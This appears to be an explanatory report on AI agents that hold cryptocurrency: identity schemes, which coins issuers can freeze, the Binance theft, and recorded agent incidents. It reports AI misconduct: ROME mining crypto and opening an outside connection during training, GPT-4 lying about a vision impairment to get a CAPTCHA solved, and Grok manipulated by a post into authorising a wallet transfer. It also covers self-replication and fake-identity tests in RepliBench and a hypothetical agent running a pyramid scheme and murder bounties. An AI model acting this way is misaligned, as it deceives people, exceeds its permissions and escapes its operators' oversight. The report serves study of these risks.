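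Responsibility is harder to assign when many people share control. The company bZeroX handed its trading software over to Ooki DAO, an organisation run by votes of its token holders, and its founders advertised the move as a way to avoid regulation. In June 2023, a US federal judge ruled that the organisation was a "person" under commodities law and ordered it to pay more than $643,000. But FATF cautions that the ruling has limited value as a precedent, because nobody appeared in court to defend the organisation.

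If an agent runs in an enclave and nobody can read its key, a court would probably ask who started the program, who can change it and who profits from it. Often there will be an answer, but if the developer is anonymous and has given up the power to change the program, a victim may be legally entitled to compensation from somebody they can't find. Know-your-customer rules are meant to prevent this, but they don't apply to the developer.

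### Identifying the agents themselves

"Know your agent" is a loose name for schemes that link an AI agent to a verified person or company. In a typical design, a company checks the market research firm's identity, then signs a digital credential for the firm's agent. The credential could state whose agent it is, how much it may spend and when its authority expires. The agent shows the credential to a seller, whose software checks the signature. If the agent misbehaves, the issuer can revoke the credential.

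ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard from August 2025, takes a different approach. It describes three public registries:

- an identity registry, where each agent has a unique token that points to a file describing it
- a reputation registry, where customers leave feedback
- a validation registry, where others record the results of checking an agent's work

Anybody can register an agent, and nobody verifies the owner's legal name. Registration lets a seller recognise an agent it has dealt with before, but the seller still doesn't know whom to sue. The token can also change hands, so somebody could buy an agent with a good reputation. Customer feedback is easy to fake, because anyone who can pay themselves millions of times through x402 can also invent a few hundred satisfied customers.

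The main objection to both approaches is that registration is voluntary. Honest companies have reasons to register, since a seller may give identified agents better terms or refuse to deal with others, but people who want to use an agent for fraud have strong reasons not to. Registration would then mostly identify the agents that cause the least trouble. Sellers could still use it to decide which agents to treat with more caution.

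Governments could use the money itself to enforce identification. A stablecoin's smart contract can contain an allow-list, so that only approved addresses can hold or transfer the token. According to FATF, a Swiss company plans a franc stablecoin that works this way. Banks or VASPs would identify the holder of each wallet, including self-hosted ones, before its address goes on the list. An AI agent could presumably use the token if an identified person registered its wallet. Hong Kong's regulator accepts allow-lists when an issuer is starting out, but expects a plan for managing the risks if the token later circulates more openly.

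An allow-list would extend customer checks to transfers of that token between self-hosted wallets, but it would also harm lawful users. FATF acknowledges that people who don't want to identify themselves, for privacy reasons, may stop using stablecoins. People who lack the right documents, or whom no bank will accept, would be shut out. A leak would also do more damage than one at a bank, because a stolen list of names and wallet addresses would reveal who made payments that are already public. FATF says most issuers instead use deny-lists, which block only addresses that somebody has already identified as a problem.

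Cryptography could reduce the loss of privacy. With a zero-knowledge proof, a person can prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. FATF reports that a French working group on smart contracts suggested using such proofs to show that a user has passed an identity check. The market research firm's agent could then prove to a seller that it belongs to a verified company, without revealing which one. If the agent cheated the seller, the seller would have no one to pursue unless the company that did the identity check had kept a record of the firm's name.

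## Can an AI agent's cryptocurrency be frozen?

Much of an AI agent's cryptocurrency can be frozen. A company that holds the agent's keys can refuse to sign a payment in any coin, and the issuers of the largest dollar stablecoins can freeze their tokens even in a self-hosted wallet. Nobody can do the same to bitcoin or SOL, the currency of the Solana network, when the agent's own software has the key. To stop those payments, the authorities have to get the key or shut down the machine that signs. Otherwise, they have to wait until somebody sends the coins to an exchange, which can freeze them.

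### Who can stop a transfer

| What the agent has | Who can stop a transfer | Legal or technical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bank deposit | The bank | The bank makes the payment itself; a court order, sanctions law or the account contract may require or allow a freeze |
| Any coin in a hosted wallet | The company that holds the keys | The company can refuse to sign, on much the same legal grounds as a bank |
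| Centrally issued stablecoin in a self-hosted wallet | The issuer | The token's contract has a list of blocked addresses |
| Stablecoin run by smart contracts, in a self-hosted wallet | Often nobody; otherwise whoever can change the contracts | The code may have no freeze function |
| Bitcoin or SOL in a self-hosted wallet | Only the keyholder, unless the network changes its rules | The coin has no issuer, though a court can give orders to a keyholder it can identify |
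| Memecoin in a self-hosted wallet | The creator, if they kept a freeze power; otherwise only the keyholder | The token's settings |

Whether an agent's cryptocurrency can be frozen depends more on who holds it than on which coin it is. An exchange can freeze a customer's bitcoin as easily as a customer's dollars, because the exchange controls the coins and the customer only has a claim on them. FATF notes that transfers between two customers of the same company mostly take place in the company's internal records, not on a blockchain. Its standards also call on countries to require these companies to carry out sanctions freezes.

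Whether cryptocurrency in a self-hosted wallet can be frozen depends largely on the coin. Most stablecoins have an issuer with some control over them, and FATF classed 90% of stablecoins as centralised in mid-2025. Others, such as DAI, have no freeze function. If such a coin is partly backed by a freezable stablecoin, that stablecoin's issuer could freeze that part of the backing, but this would hurt everyone who holds the coin, not just the suspect.

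Only some memecoins can be frozen. On Solana, a token's creator can keep the power to freeze other people's tokens or give it up permanently. Buyers have good reason to prefer a coin whose creator has given it up, because a creator with that power could stop them from selling. A court that wants tokens frozen may also struggle to find an anonymous creator.

### How an issuer freezes tokens

Suppose a thief has copied the key to the market research firm's self-hosted wallet, which contains $3,000 in USDC. Circle, the issuer, can stop the tokens from moving, although it can't take the key away from the thief.

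Tether freezes USDT, the stablecoin it issues, in response to police requests, US sanctions and its own monitoring of the blockchain, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide to its policies by the law firm EMM Legal. Police can often get a freeze before they start formal legal proceedings. Courts can also order one, and AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* reports that the US GENIUS Act requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens under a lawful court order.

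The issuer then looks up the address on the public ledger. FATF points out that the issuer can freeze the address without knowing who owns it.

Next, the issuer sends a transaction that adds the address to the list in the token's contract. For USDC, only an account with the "blocklister" role can do this, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets*. The freeze takes effect once the blockchain processes this transaction, so a transfer processed earlier still goes through.

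After that, the thief can still sign a valid payment, but the contract checks the list and rejects it. An x402 payment from the agent would also fail to settle, and the seller would keep its data. The freeze covers only this token, so any SOL or ether the same key controls can still move.

The two big stablecoin issuers, Circle and Tether, freeze addresses slightly differently. Circle says a blocked address can neither send nor receive its stablecoins. An address blocked by Tether can apparently still receive USDT, Tether's stablecoin. The analytics company BitOK found that people had sent $65.7 million in USDT to 463 wallets that Tether had already blocked, according to COINTURK's *Tether, dondurulan USDT'lerin 1,28 milyar dolarını yeniden ihraç etti*. Tether later destroyed those tokens. A customer who paid an agent at such an address would have lost the money.

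Circle also says it can block only whole addresses, not individual tokens. If a stranger sent the agent $10 in stolen USDC and Circle blocked the agent's address in response, the firm would also lose access to its own $3,000. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, warned of this risk and noted that some of the wallets in that freeze did not belong to the hackers. Even a careful agent can't eliminate the risk, because it can't refuse a deposit.

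A freeze doesn't return the money, but the issuer can then destroy ("burn") the frozen tokens and create the same number at an address that belongs to the rightful owner. FATF encourages issuers to build in this power, partly so that they can carry out confiscation orders. In our example, the firm would then have its $3,000 at a new address, and the thief's copy of the key would work only for the old, empty one.

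An issuer may be able to add further powers later if its contract is upgradeable. The code at an address can't change, but an upgradeable contract passes its work to a second contract, which its owner can replace. According to CryptoSlate, Circle's contract is upgradeable and also "pausable", which means Circle can stop all transfers of the token.

### How much Tether and Circle have frozen

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, according to The National's *Binance receives Abu Dhabi court order to 'freeze' assets after $6.3bn heist* (2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking unit. Tether froze more than $1.5 billion of the stolen money, bringing the total it had frozen to over 7 billion USDT, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). In April, Tether had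 put that total at more than $4.4 billion.

The best running total of Circle's freezes comes from AMLBot, a compliance company that reads the blocked addresses off the blockchain. It counted about $109 million in USDC at roughly 372 addresses from the token's launch to early 2026. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Circle then froze $823 million after the Binance theft, more than seven times AMLBot's total.

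| Issuer | Amount frozen | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | More than $4.4 billion | To April 2026 | Tether |
| Tether | More than 7 billion USDT | To about the end of October 2026 | Tether, reported by The Paypers |
| Circle | About $109 million | To early 2026 | AMLBot |
| Circle | $823 million | After the Binance theft only | Chowdhary |
| Mostly Tether and Circle | About $2.5 billion | To the end of 2025 | Elliptic, reported by ForkLog |

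Tether's figures seem high compared with an outside count. Elliptic, an analytics company, found that all issuers together had frozen about $2.5 billion by the end of 2025, so Tether would have had to freeze at least $1.9 billion in the next four months to reach its April figure. The two largest cases reported for that period, worth $544 million and $344 million, add up to less than half of that. Tether may be counting money it helped others seize, while Elliptic counted what was in wallets when issuers blocked them. Either way, issuers have used this power thousands of times.

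### How long a freeze takes

Tether says it froze the Binance money within 30 minutes of the theft. The case was unusually favourable for a quick freeze because the victim was one of the world's biggest exchanges, the sums were enormous, and there was little doubt that a crime had happened.

Tether runs a joint unit with the blockchain network TRON and the analytics company TRM Labs. The unit says it has frozen assets within 24 hours in several account takeovers and violent crimes, according to Unchained's *T3 Financial Crime Unit says it has frozen more than $450 million*. An issuer can also freeze funds before a sanction is public. In April, Tether acted on information from US authorities and froze $344 million at two addresses. The next day, the US Treasury publicly linked the addresses to Iran's central bank.

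Sometimes a freeze comes too late. In the spring of 2026, thieves stole from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading service, and moved $230 million in USDC without Circle blocking it. CryptoSlate reported allegations that Circle had been slow to respond to 15 thefts since 2022, involving $420 million in total.

Days before the Drift theft, Circle froze 16 wallets that legitimate businesses used for daily operations. According to AMLBot, the freeze resulted from a sealed civil lawsuit in a federal court in New York, and one of the addresses was a smart contract that moved assets between blockchains for many users. AMLBot argued that a manual check would have caught this. The Block reported in *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* (2026) that Circle had restored at least one of the wallets by 25 March.

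The two cases make Circle look both too slow and too hasty, but some of this is hard to avoid. Thieves can move the money while an issuer waits for a court order, but an issuer that acts within half an hour can't investigate much first. The Circle case also shows that mistakes can happen even when an issuer waits for a court.

Mistakes matter because freezes often last a long time. BitOK found that Tether had released 19% of the USDT it froze on Ethereum in the year from May 2024, but only 1.2% of what it froze in the following year. Tether had less time to release the later funds, so the drop doesn't prove that it became stricter. But on the Tron network, 94% of the USDT that Tether had frozen before May 2024 was still frozen two years later.

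The amount lost during a delay depends on who is spending the money. If the firm's agent is faulty and spends $50 a day on useless data, a freeze that takes 24 hours still saves $2,950 of the $3,000. A thief with the key can take all of it in one payment. Issuer freezes therefore work better against gradual losses than against theft, although issuers mostly use them against theft and other crimes.

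### An agent with $10,000

Suppose the firm's agent has $10,000. Of this, $4,000 is in an exchange account, and the rest is in a self-hosted wallet with $3,000 in USDC, $2,000 in SOL and $1,000 in a memecoin. Only the agent's software has the wallet's key. The agent has started ignoring its instructions, and the firm wants to stop all its spending.

The firm can easily stop the agent from spending the $4,000 held at the exchange, because the firm is the exchange's customer and can revoke the agent's access itself. If the firm were the suspect, the police could ask the exchange to freeze the account.

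Circle can freeze the $3,000 in USDC if it has a good enough reason and acts before the agent moves the money. That brings the total that a company can freeze to $7,000. Nobody can block the other $3,000 by adding an address to a list, which leaves three possibilities.

The authorities could get the key. In 2022, US investigators with a search warrant opened files in a suspect's online account and found the keys to a wallet containing bitcoin stolen from the exchange Bitfinex. They seized more than 94,000 bitcoin, then worth over $3.6 billion. If an AI agent keeps its key in a file on a rented server, police could search for it in the same way. They would then have to move the coins to their own address before the agent spent them. If a person has the key, a court can order them to hand it over or leave the money alone, and punish them if they disobey. Neither method works well if the only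 key is inside a properly designed enclave.

The firm or its hosting company could instead switch off the machine that signs the agent's transactions. This stops the agent at once, unless a copy of its software is running elsewhere with the same key. It doesn't give anyone the money, and wiping the only copy of the key would lock the money up permanently, which no court-ordered freeze would do.

The last possibility is to wait until the money reaches an off-ramp, a service that changes cryptocurrency into ordinary money. FATF describes how investigators trace funds from one address to the next, set up alerts and look for the point where somebody cashes out. If the SOL arrives at an exchange that cooperates, the exchange can hold it. This fails if the agent spends the SOL directly with sellers who keep it. The memecoin is harder to spend, so the agent would probably have to sell it first,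 perhaps for much less than $1,000. If the buyer paid in USDC, Circle could freeze that USDC.

The $7,000 figure can change whenever the agent exchanges one coin for another, because the exchange can move money into or out of an issuer's control. The FBI saw the Binance thieves converting their stolen assets into ether, which has no issuer.

### Is an agent's money beyond freezing?

The Binance theft gives a rough idea of how much stolen cryptocurrency can be frozen when companies act quickly. By 31 October, two days later, exchanges, issuers and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the stolen money. Tether and Circle together accounted for at least $2.3 billion of this.

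The market report *Stablecoins* (2026) cites a court file in Abu Dhabi that listed $2.5 billion in USDT, $826 million in USDC and $132 million in other stablecoins. Circle's freeze covered nearly all of the listed USDC, while Tether's initial freeze covered about 60% of the listed USDT. Tether may have frozen more since. The file also listed $1.42 billion in bitcoin, which has no issuer that could freeze it.

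Agents probably keep a larger share of their spending money in freezable coins than the thieves did, because agents mostly pay in stablecoins. But an agent may own different coins from the ones it spends. Truth Terminal's wallet was full of memecoins, which Circle and Tether could not have frozen. The authorities could still have gone to Andy Ayrey, who controlled the wallet.

A court can also issue a freezing order that covers bitcoin or ether, but the order binds people, not the network. In November the Abu Dhabi court issued a worldwide order for up to $6.5 billion against the unknown Binance thieves. It gave them until 30 November to disclose under oath any assets above $50,000. Hackers working for North Korea seem unlikely to comply. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets* (2026) describes a more practical part of the order,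 a regularly updated list of about 26,000 addresses that exchanges and issuers can use to identify stolen money. The court also told 18 companies, none of them accused of wrongdoing, to keep existing freezes in place.

A list like this makes stolen ether harder to sell through any exchange that checks deposits against it. But tracing has limits. After thieves took nearly $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, they spread the money over more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets, according to FATF. Investigators could see every transfer, but they had to follow a great many before the money reached somebody willing to exchange it.

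In principle, the people who run a blockchain can overrule a keyholder by changing the network's software. Ethereum did this in 2016. That June, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's code prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. In July, most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could get their money back.

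This was a one-off exception to the rule that only the keyholder can move funds. It didn't erase the theft or any other transaction, though people often call it a reversal. Some users objected so strongly that they kept running the old software, and their version of the blockchain, without the exception, survives as Ethereum Classic.

The circumstances were exceptional. Ethereum was a year old, The DAO held about 14% of all ether, and the delay gave people time to argue and agree. Ethereum did not do the same after the much larger Bybit theft, and it would certainly not do so for an agent's $3,000.

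Some people have tried to create dollar tokens that nobody can freeze. FATF (2026) reported in its July update that a stablecoin issuer had frozen more than $29 million in a wallet linked to a Cambodian financial conglomerate, which had laundered money for organised crime. The conglomerate then launched its own dollar token and advertised it as immune to freezes. FATF directly links the launch to the freeze.

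The case proves that a determined group can issue a token without a freeze function, which was never technically difficult. But a token is useful only if other people accept it. An agent that buys data from sellers who want USDC can't pay them with a criminal group's own dollar token, and holders have to trust that the group has the dollars to back it. Such tokens are a bigger danger among criminals who mostly trade with one another, because they don't need ordinary sellers to accept them.

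Moving a stablecoin between blockchains can also make it harder to freeze. Somebody may lock the original tokens in a contract on one network and create "wrapped" tokens that represent them on another. The issuer controls the originals but may be unable to freeze one holder's wrapped tokens. It could freeze the contract that holds all the originals, but that would also harm everybody else whose wrapped tokens depend on it.

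Most of the money agents are known to spend can therefore be frozen. SOL or bitcoin that only the agent can sign for generally can't be, until it reaches a company that can freeze it.

### Persuading somebody to act

For an ordinary firm with a misbehaving agent, the larger problem may be getting anyone to use these powers. The firm can stop the exchange account on its own, but it has no right to have the USDC frozen, because it probably has no contract with Circle, which issues USDC. Circle also can't easily tell whether the wallet belongs to the firm, the agent's operator or a stranger.

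The firm could report a theft if somebody had copied the key. It would have a much weaker case if the agent had bought bad data, since the firm gave it the money to buy data. EMM Legal's list of reasons for a Tether freeze doesn't include a complaint from a dissatisfied owner. The firm could ask a court for an order, and the New York case shows that a private lawsuit can produce one. But the legal fees could easily exceed $3,000.

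Issuers and police also tend to deal with far larger sums than the $3,000 the firm has at stake. Tether says it has frozen about 1.6 billion USDT in more than 3,590 wallets for the US Justice Department, the FBI and the Secret Service. That averages roughly $446,000 per wallet, about 150 times the firm's sum. A few huge cases pull the average up, so issuers may well freeze small wallets too, especially when they are part of a bigger investigation. But a single complaint about $3,000 is unlikely to get the half-hour response that Binance got.

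Getting the money back takes even longer. The National reported that some issuers and exchanges want a formal court order before they release frozen assets, and even Binance had to get one. The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026) stresses that such an order doesn't mean the victim has recovered anything. Tether says it has reissued $1.28 billion to victims and law enforcement, about 18% of everything it has frozen. Victims must prove the tokens were theirs, which can take months or years when several countries are involved.

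Tether may also charge a fee. Bloomberg reported that Tether's lawyers had discussed charging up to 20% to reissue tokens in some cases, according to COINTURK. Tether says its fees help cover the service's legal costs. If the firm's $3,000 were in USDT and Tether charged the full 20%, the firm would get back $2,400, before paying its own lawyers.

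## What have AI agents done with money they could move?

AI agents have given money away by mistake and paid it to attackers, and one appears to have mined cryptocurrency on its developers' computers without being told to. Published accounts often differ on the sums and sometimes on the cause.

### A $300 gift that became $442,000

On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, a developer who works at OpenAI, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde an account on X and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, its task was to turn the money into $1 million. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash, Pash says he told it to be itself and have fun. Strangers soon launched a memecoin called LOBSTAR, gave the agent 5% of the supply, and arranged for its wallet to receive fees whenever people traded it.

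The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sent it to people who begged for money on X. On 22 February, someone asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR, then sent that person all 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens in its wallet.

Pash traced the mistake to a crash. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a framework that keeps an agent's current conversation separate from the notes it saves to disk. That morning, a tool name longer than the AI provider's 200-character limit had made the conversation unusable. Pash started a new session, which kept the notes but not the conversation, and told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages. The agent learned to send tokens to beggars, but not that it already had 52 million of them, which it had never written down. It checked its balance only after buying the $300 worth of tokens,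 and mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought.

Marino and Juels write that the agent meant to tip $100 in SOL and that this pushed up the price of SOL by 32%. Pash gives a different amount and a different token, and the price of LOBSTAR rose, not SOL. Estimates of the gift's value also vary. HodlFM gives its market value when the agent sent it, while ForkLog reports a lower figure that the agent posted.

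| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $300 | The gift the agent was trying to make | Pash |
| $441,788 | The tokens it sent, at the market price | HodlFM |
| About $450,000 | The same tokens | Pash |
| About $250,000 | The same tokens, according to the agent | ForkLog |
| About $40,000 | What the recipient got by selling them | SolanaFloor |

At the market price, $300 would have bought about 36,000 tokens, so the agent sent nearly 1,500 times too many. The recipient got only $40,000 for them, 9% of their market value. Selling a large amount of a memecoin pushes its price down, so Truth Terminal could not have sold all its holdings at the market price either.

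People on X noticed the mistake before Pash did, and he at first suspected an attack. Nobody returned the tokens. But the publicity set off a burst of trading in LOBSTAR, which brought in more fees, and Pash says the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. HodlFM reported unconfirmed suspicions that the transfer was a publicity stunt. The public ledger proves that the tokens moved, but the explanation comes from Pash, whose account is detailed and plausible, though he had something to gain from the attention.

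A limit on the value of each transfer would have prevented the loss, if it covered memecoins, which Circle's transfer caps don't.

Lobstar Wilde, which misread its own balance, also paid people $500 each for errands, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone. It disqualified three other people for sending fake evidence, including AI-generated images.

### Attackers who got paid

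AIxbt is a bot that posts about cryptocurrency markets on X and could make payments from a wallet. On 18 March 2025 it sent an attacker 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. Marino and Juels call this a command injection attack, a term that suggests somebody fooled the AI model with a message.

The bot's developer, known as rxbt, gave a different explanation at the time, saying that an intruder had got into the dashboard used to manage the bot and queued two replies that triggered the payment. According to rxbt, the AI itself had not been manipulated. If so, a better model would not have prevented the payment, because the bot was built to obey orders from the dashboard. The developer had a motive to defend the model, but the explanation is more believable because it also admitted a weakness in the bot's security.

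The developer moved the bot to new servers, changed its keys and reported the attacker's addresses to exchanges. Nobody seems to have recovered the ether, which has no issuer that could freeze it.

In May 2026 an attacker manipulated Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, into authorising a transfer from its cryptocurrency wallet. Grok posts replies on X, and a service called Bankr carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people order in posts. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that about $150,000 in a token called DRB left the wallet. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, also lists a report that puts the loss at $200,000.

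The attacker did not need the private key to Grok's wallet, because in practice anyone who could get Grok to post the right words could control the wallet. Bankr's founder said that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet, and that nobody at xAI administered Grok's. According to CryptoSlate, a membership token in the wallet had also expanded what it could transfer.

Bankr, whose reputation is at stake, says it recovered about 80% of the funds, or roughly $120,000, and that the rest is in dispute. Grok's following a stranger's instructions is more worrying than a hacked dashboard, because Grok was meant to answer strangers. People had tried similar tricks on Truth Terminal, but it had no way to pay them. xAI may never have decided to give Grok a wallet, so a company that reviews only the tools it builds for its own model could miss a risk like this.

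### An agent that mined cryptocurrency during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reports that an AI agent called ROME mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for its own training. Mining means doing the calculations that add blocks to a proof-of-work blockchain, in return for new coins.

The team was using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised severe alarms about traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network. At first the team suspected a configuration error or a break-in. But the alarms kept recurring irregularly over several training runs, and their times matched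 episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that produced the traffic.

In one episode, the agent also opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have let somebody bypass the firewall. No prompt asked for the connection or the mining, and the agent's tasks didn't require either.

The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects", which implies that they served some other goal. Marino and Juels explain that money helps with almost any goal, so a system trained to achieve goals may learn to acquire it. That is a reasonable worry, but the team's account doesn't show that mining helped ROME with anything. ROME was also trained on code from about a million software repositories, so it could have been imitating something it had seen there.

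It is also unclear whether ROME ever had any money. Mining software sends its earnings to whatever address it is given, and the paper does not identify the address, the coin or the amount. The known loss was the computing power diverted from training.

The mining itself is fairly credible, because a firewall detected the traffic independently of the agent's logs and the team had little to gain from reporting that it had lost control of its own servers. But outsiders have only the team's word that the agent was responsible, and an intruder or an employee could have had an obvious motive to mine coins on somebody else's hardware. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately answered its questions. The team tightened the agent's restrictions and trained it on tasks with hidden security traps and on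 examples of completing them safely.

### Can a model get money and copy itself?

Researchers have been testing since 2023 whether an AI model could obtain money and computing power, copy itself to another machine and keep running there. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March that year, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested early versions of it. The researchers gave the model a program for running code, a small amount of money and access to a language model to see whether it could make more money, set up copies of itself and protect itself from being shut down. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI said the model was ineffective at these tasks.

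In the best-known episode, GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. A researcher operated the website for the model, so GPT-4 did not hire the worker independently. The episode still showed that software can get past a check designed to stop it with a person's help.

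Marino and Juels note that such evaluations have also tested whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. This is a weak test of whether a model can acquire resources, since a new wallet is empty.

The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, built a larger set of tests called RepliBench. Its 86 tasks cover four things that a model would need to do:

- obtain resources
- copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
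- set up copies on other computers
- keep them running for a long time

AISI tested five leading models in 2025. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread copies of themselves, but they struggled to pass know-your-customer checks and to keep copies running. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving rapidly.

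In 15 of the 20 task groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a generous standard, because a model can meet it with a success rate of only about 6.7% per attempt (1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 50%). That rate might be enough for copying a file, where a failed attempt does little harm, but a bank would probably notice if the same customer failed its identity check nine times.

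Two of the tasks directly involve identity. In one, the model signs up for an Amazon cloud account, with simulated email and text-message verification. In the other, it must pass a simple know-your-customer check using fabricated identity evidence. AISI considers this ability crucial to whether a rogue agent could use the ordinary financial system. But a model that passes this simple check may still fail a real one, which can involve trained staff and government records.

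Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI, which published the results in its Frontier AI Trends Report, stresses that the improvement has appeared only in controlled, simplified environments. The report also describes a separate rise, from under 5% to over 40%, on software tasks that take about an hour.

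A model that succeeds on 60% of separate tasks may complete the whole four-stage sequence less often. If each stage had an independent 60% chance of success, the model would complete all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6^4). Retries would raise this figure, and one very difficult stage could bring it close to zero.

The identity check may have been that difficult stage in early 2025, but it is less clear whether it still is. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, a consultancy's summary of the December report, reports that models had also become more successful at passing identity checks. That would fit the overall trend, but the summary gives no separate success rate for those tasks. An agent whose operator has already given it a funded wallet can start spending without passing a bank's check, so the hardest money-related task in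 RepliBench is a poor measure of what that agent can do.

### Can agents earn money?

In October and November 2025, a research company called Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Derivatives let a trader make bets larger than their balance, which magnifies both gains and losses. The models all received the same market data and chose their own trades.

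| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

Together the models turned $60,000 into about $43,000, a loss of 28%, which shows that access to a market isn't a reliable source of income. The results don't show that Qwen was a good trader or GPT-5 an especially bad one, because each model had only one short trading run, and a few lucky or unlucky bets with borrowed money can decide the result. These models are a year old, and newer ones might do better, though they would be competing against traders who can use the same models.

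In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Over about a month, the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to people who asked, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. In a later phase, with newer models and stricter procedures, the business mostly stopped losing money. Customers in both phases were largely Anthropic staff, some of whom enjoyed trying to trick Claude, so the results may not apply to other shops.

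Agents might also make money by stealing it. Researchers working with Anthropic tested this in December 2025 on simulated copies of blockchains, using 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The models' training data could have covered some of these attacks, so the fairer test was on 34 contracts attacked after that data ended. The models succeeded against 19 of these, and the simulated thefts were worth up to $4.6 million.

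The researchers then tried 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated theft. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving a surplus of $218, or about 6%. That margin is small, but it would grow if models got cheaper or better at finding flaws.

Later models have done better. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released a similar benchmark, EVMbench, in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72% on its tests of exploiting flaws, while GPT-5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, scored 32%. The tests also ran in an isolated environment, on flaws that human auditors had already found. Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix mistakes before they launch a contract.

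Outside experiments, agents have received the largest sums by attracting attention. Truth Terminal received its fortune as gifts, and Lobstar Wilde earned fees because people found it entertaining enough to trade a coin named after it. Neither case shows that an agent could sell useful work at a profit. Axios mentions an agent built by Dan Botero, an engineer at the company Anon, that decided without prompting to look for a job, but that doesn't show it could earn a living.

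### Has an agent kept money from its operator?

There seems to be no documented case of an AI agent keeping money that its operator was trying to take back. Lobstar Wilde gave its tokens away, and Pash could still start and stop it. AIxbt and Grok transferred money to attackers. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues still treated unstoppable autonomous agents as a possible danger for researchers to assess, and did not report that one existed.

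In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories also got into outside computer systems during training or tests. The published reports mainly cover access to computers and data, and don't establish that an agent took any money.

An AI agent could have moved money outside its operator's control without anyone reporting it. The ledger doesn't show which payments were made by AI agents, and an operator who had lost control of one might not disclose it. Of the reported cases, ROME comes closest, since it apparently used its developers' computers to mine cryptocurrency without permission. But the developers could still change its training and restrict its access, and it isn't known whether the mining ever paid out, or to whom.

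## Does having its own money free an AI agent from the people who run it?

An AI agent with its own money can keep running if its operator stops paying its bills, but the operator can still switch it off. Having its own money matters most when the operator has disappeared or doesn't mind the agent doing harm. Researchers disagree about how much independence the money provides, partly because some are considering the agent itself and others the programs it can leave behind on a blockchain.

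### An agent that starts a pyramid scheme

Marino and Juels imagine an operator who tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency however it sees fit. Though the operator never asked for fraud, the agent writes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, paying earlier members with later members' money. They use this example to explain three new sources of harm, which they say don't arise when an agent has access only to ordinary money.

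Marino and Juels use "autonomy" to mean that nobody may be able to stop what the agent does with its funds. While the agent is running, it can collect the proceeds from its smart contract and spend them on other harmful activities. Nobody can delete the contract from the blockchain, so it can still take money from new victims after somebody switches the agent off. Marino and Juels also include steps that look innocent, such as ordinary trading to pay for computers that the agent later uses in a cyberattack.

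"Anonymity" means the contract is hard to trace to its author. If investigators can't tell which agent wrote it, they don't know which one to shut down. They also can't tell how many other frauds agents commit, so they may put too much or too little effort into the problem.

"Automaticity" is about getting help from strangers. A smart contract can guarantee payment, so people will work for an agent they have no reason to trust. In the example, the agent takes the proceeds of its scheme, bets on the deaths of politicians, and publishes a contract that offers a reward for killing them. A person who tries to claim the reward may not know that an AI offered it, and the offer could outlast the agent. Honest suppliers might also sell computing time to the agent without knowing that their customer is an AI.

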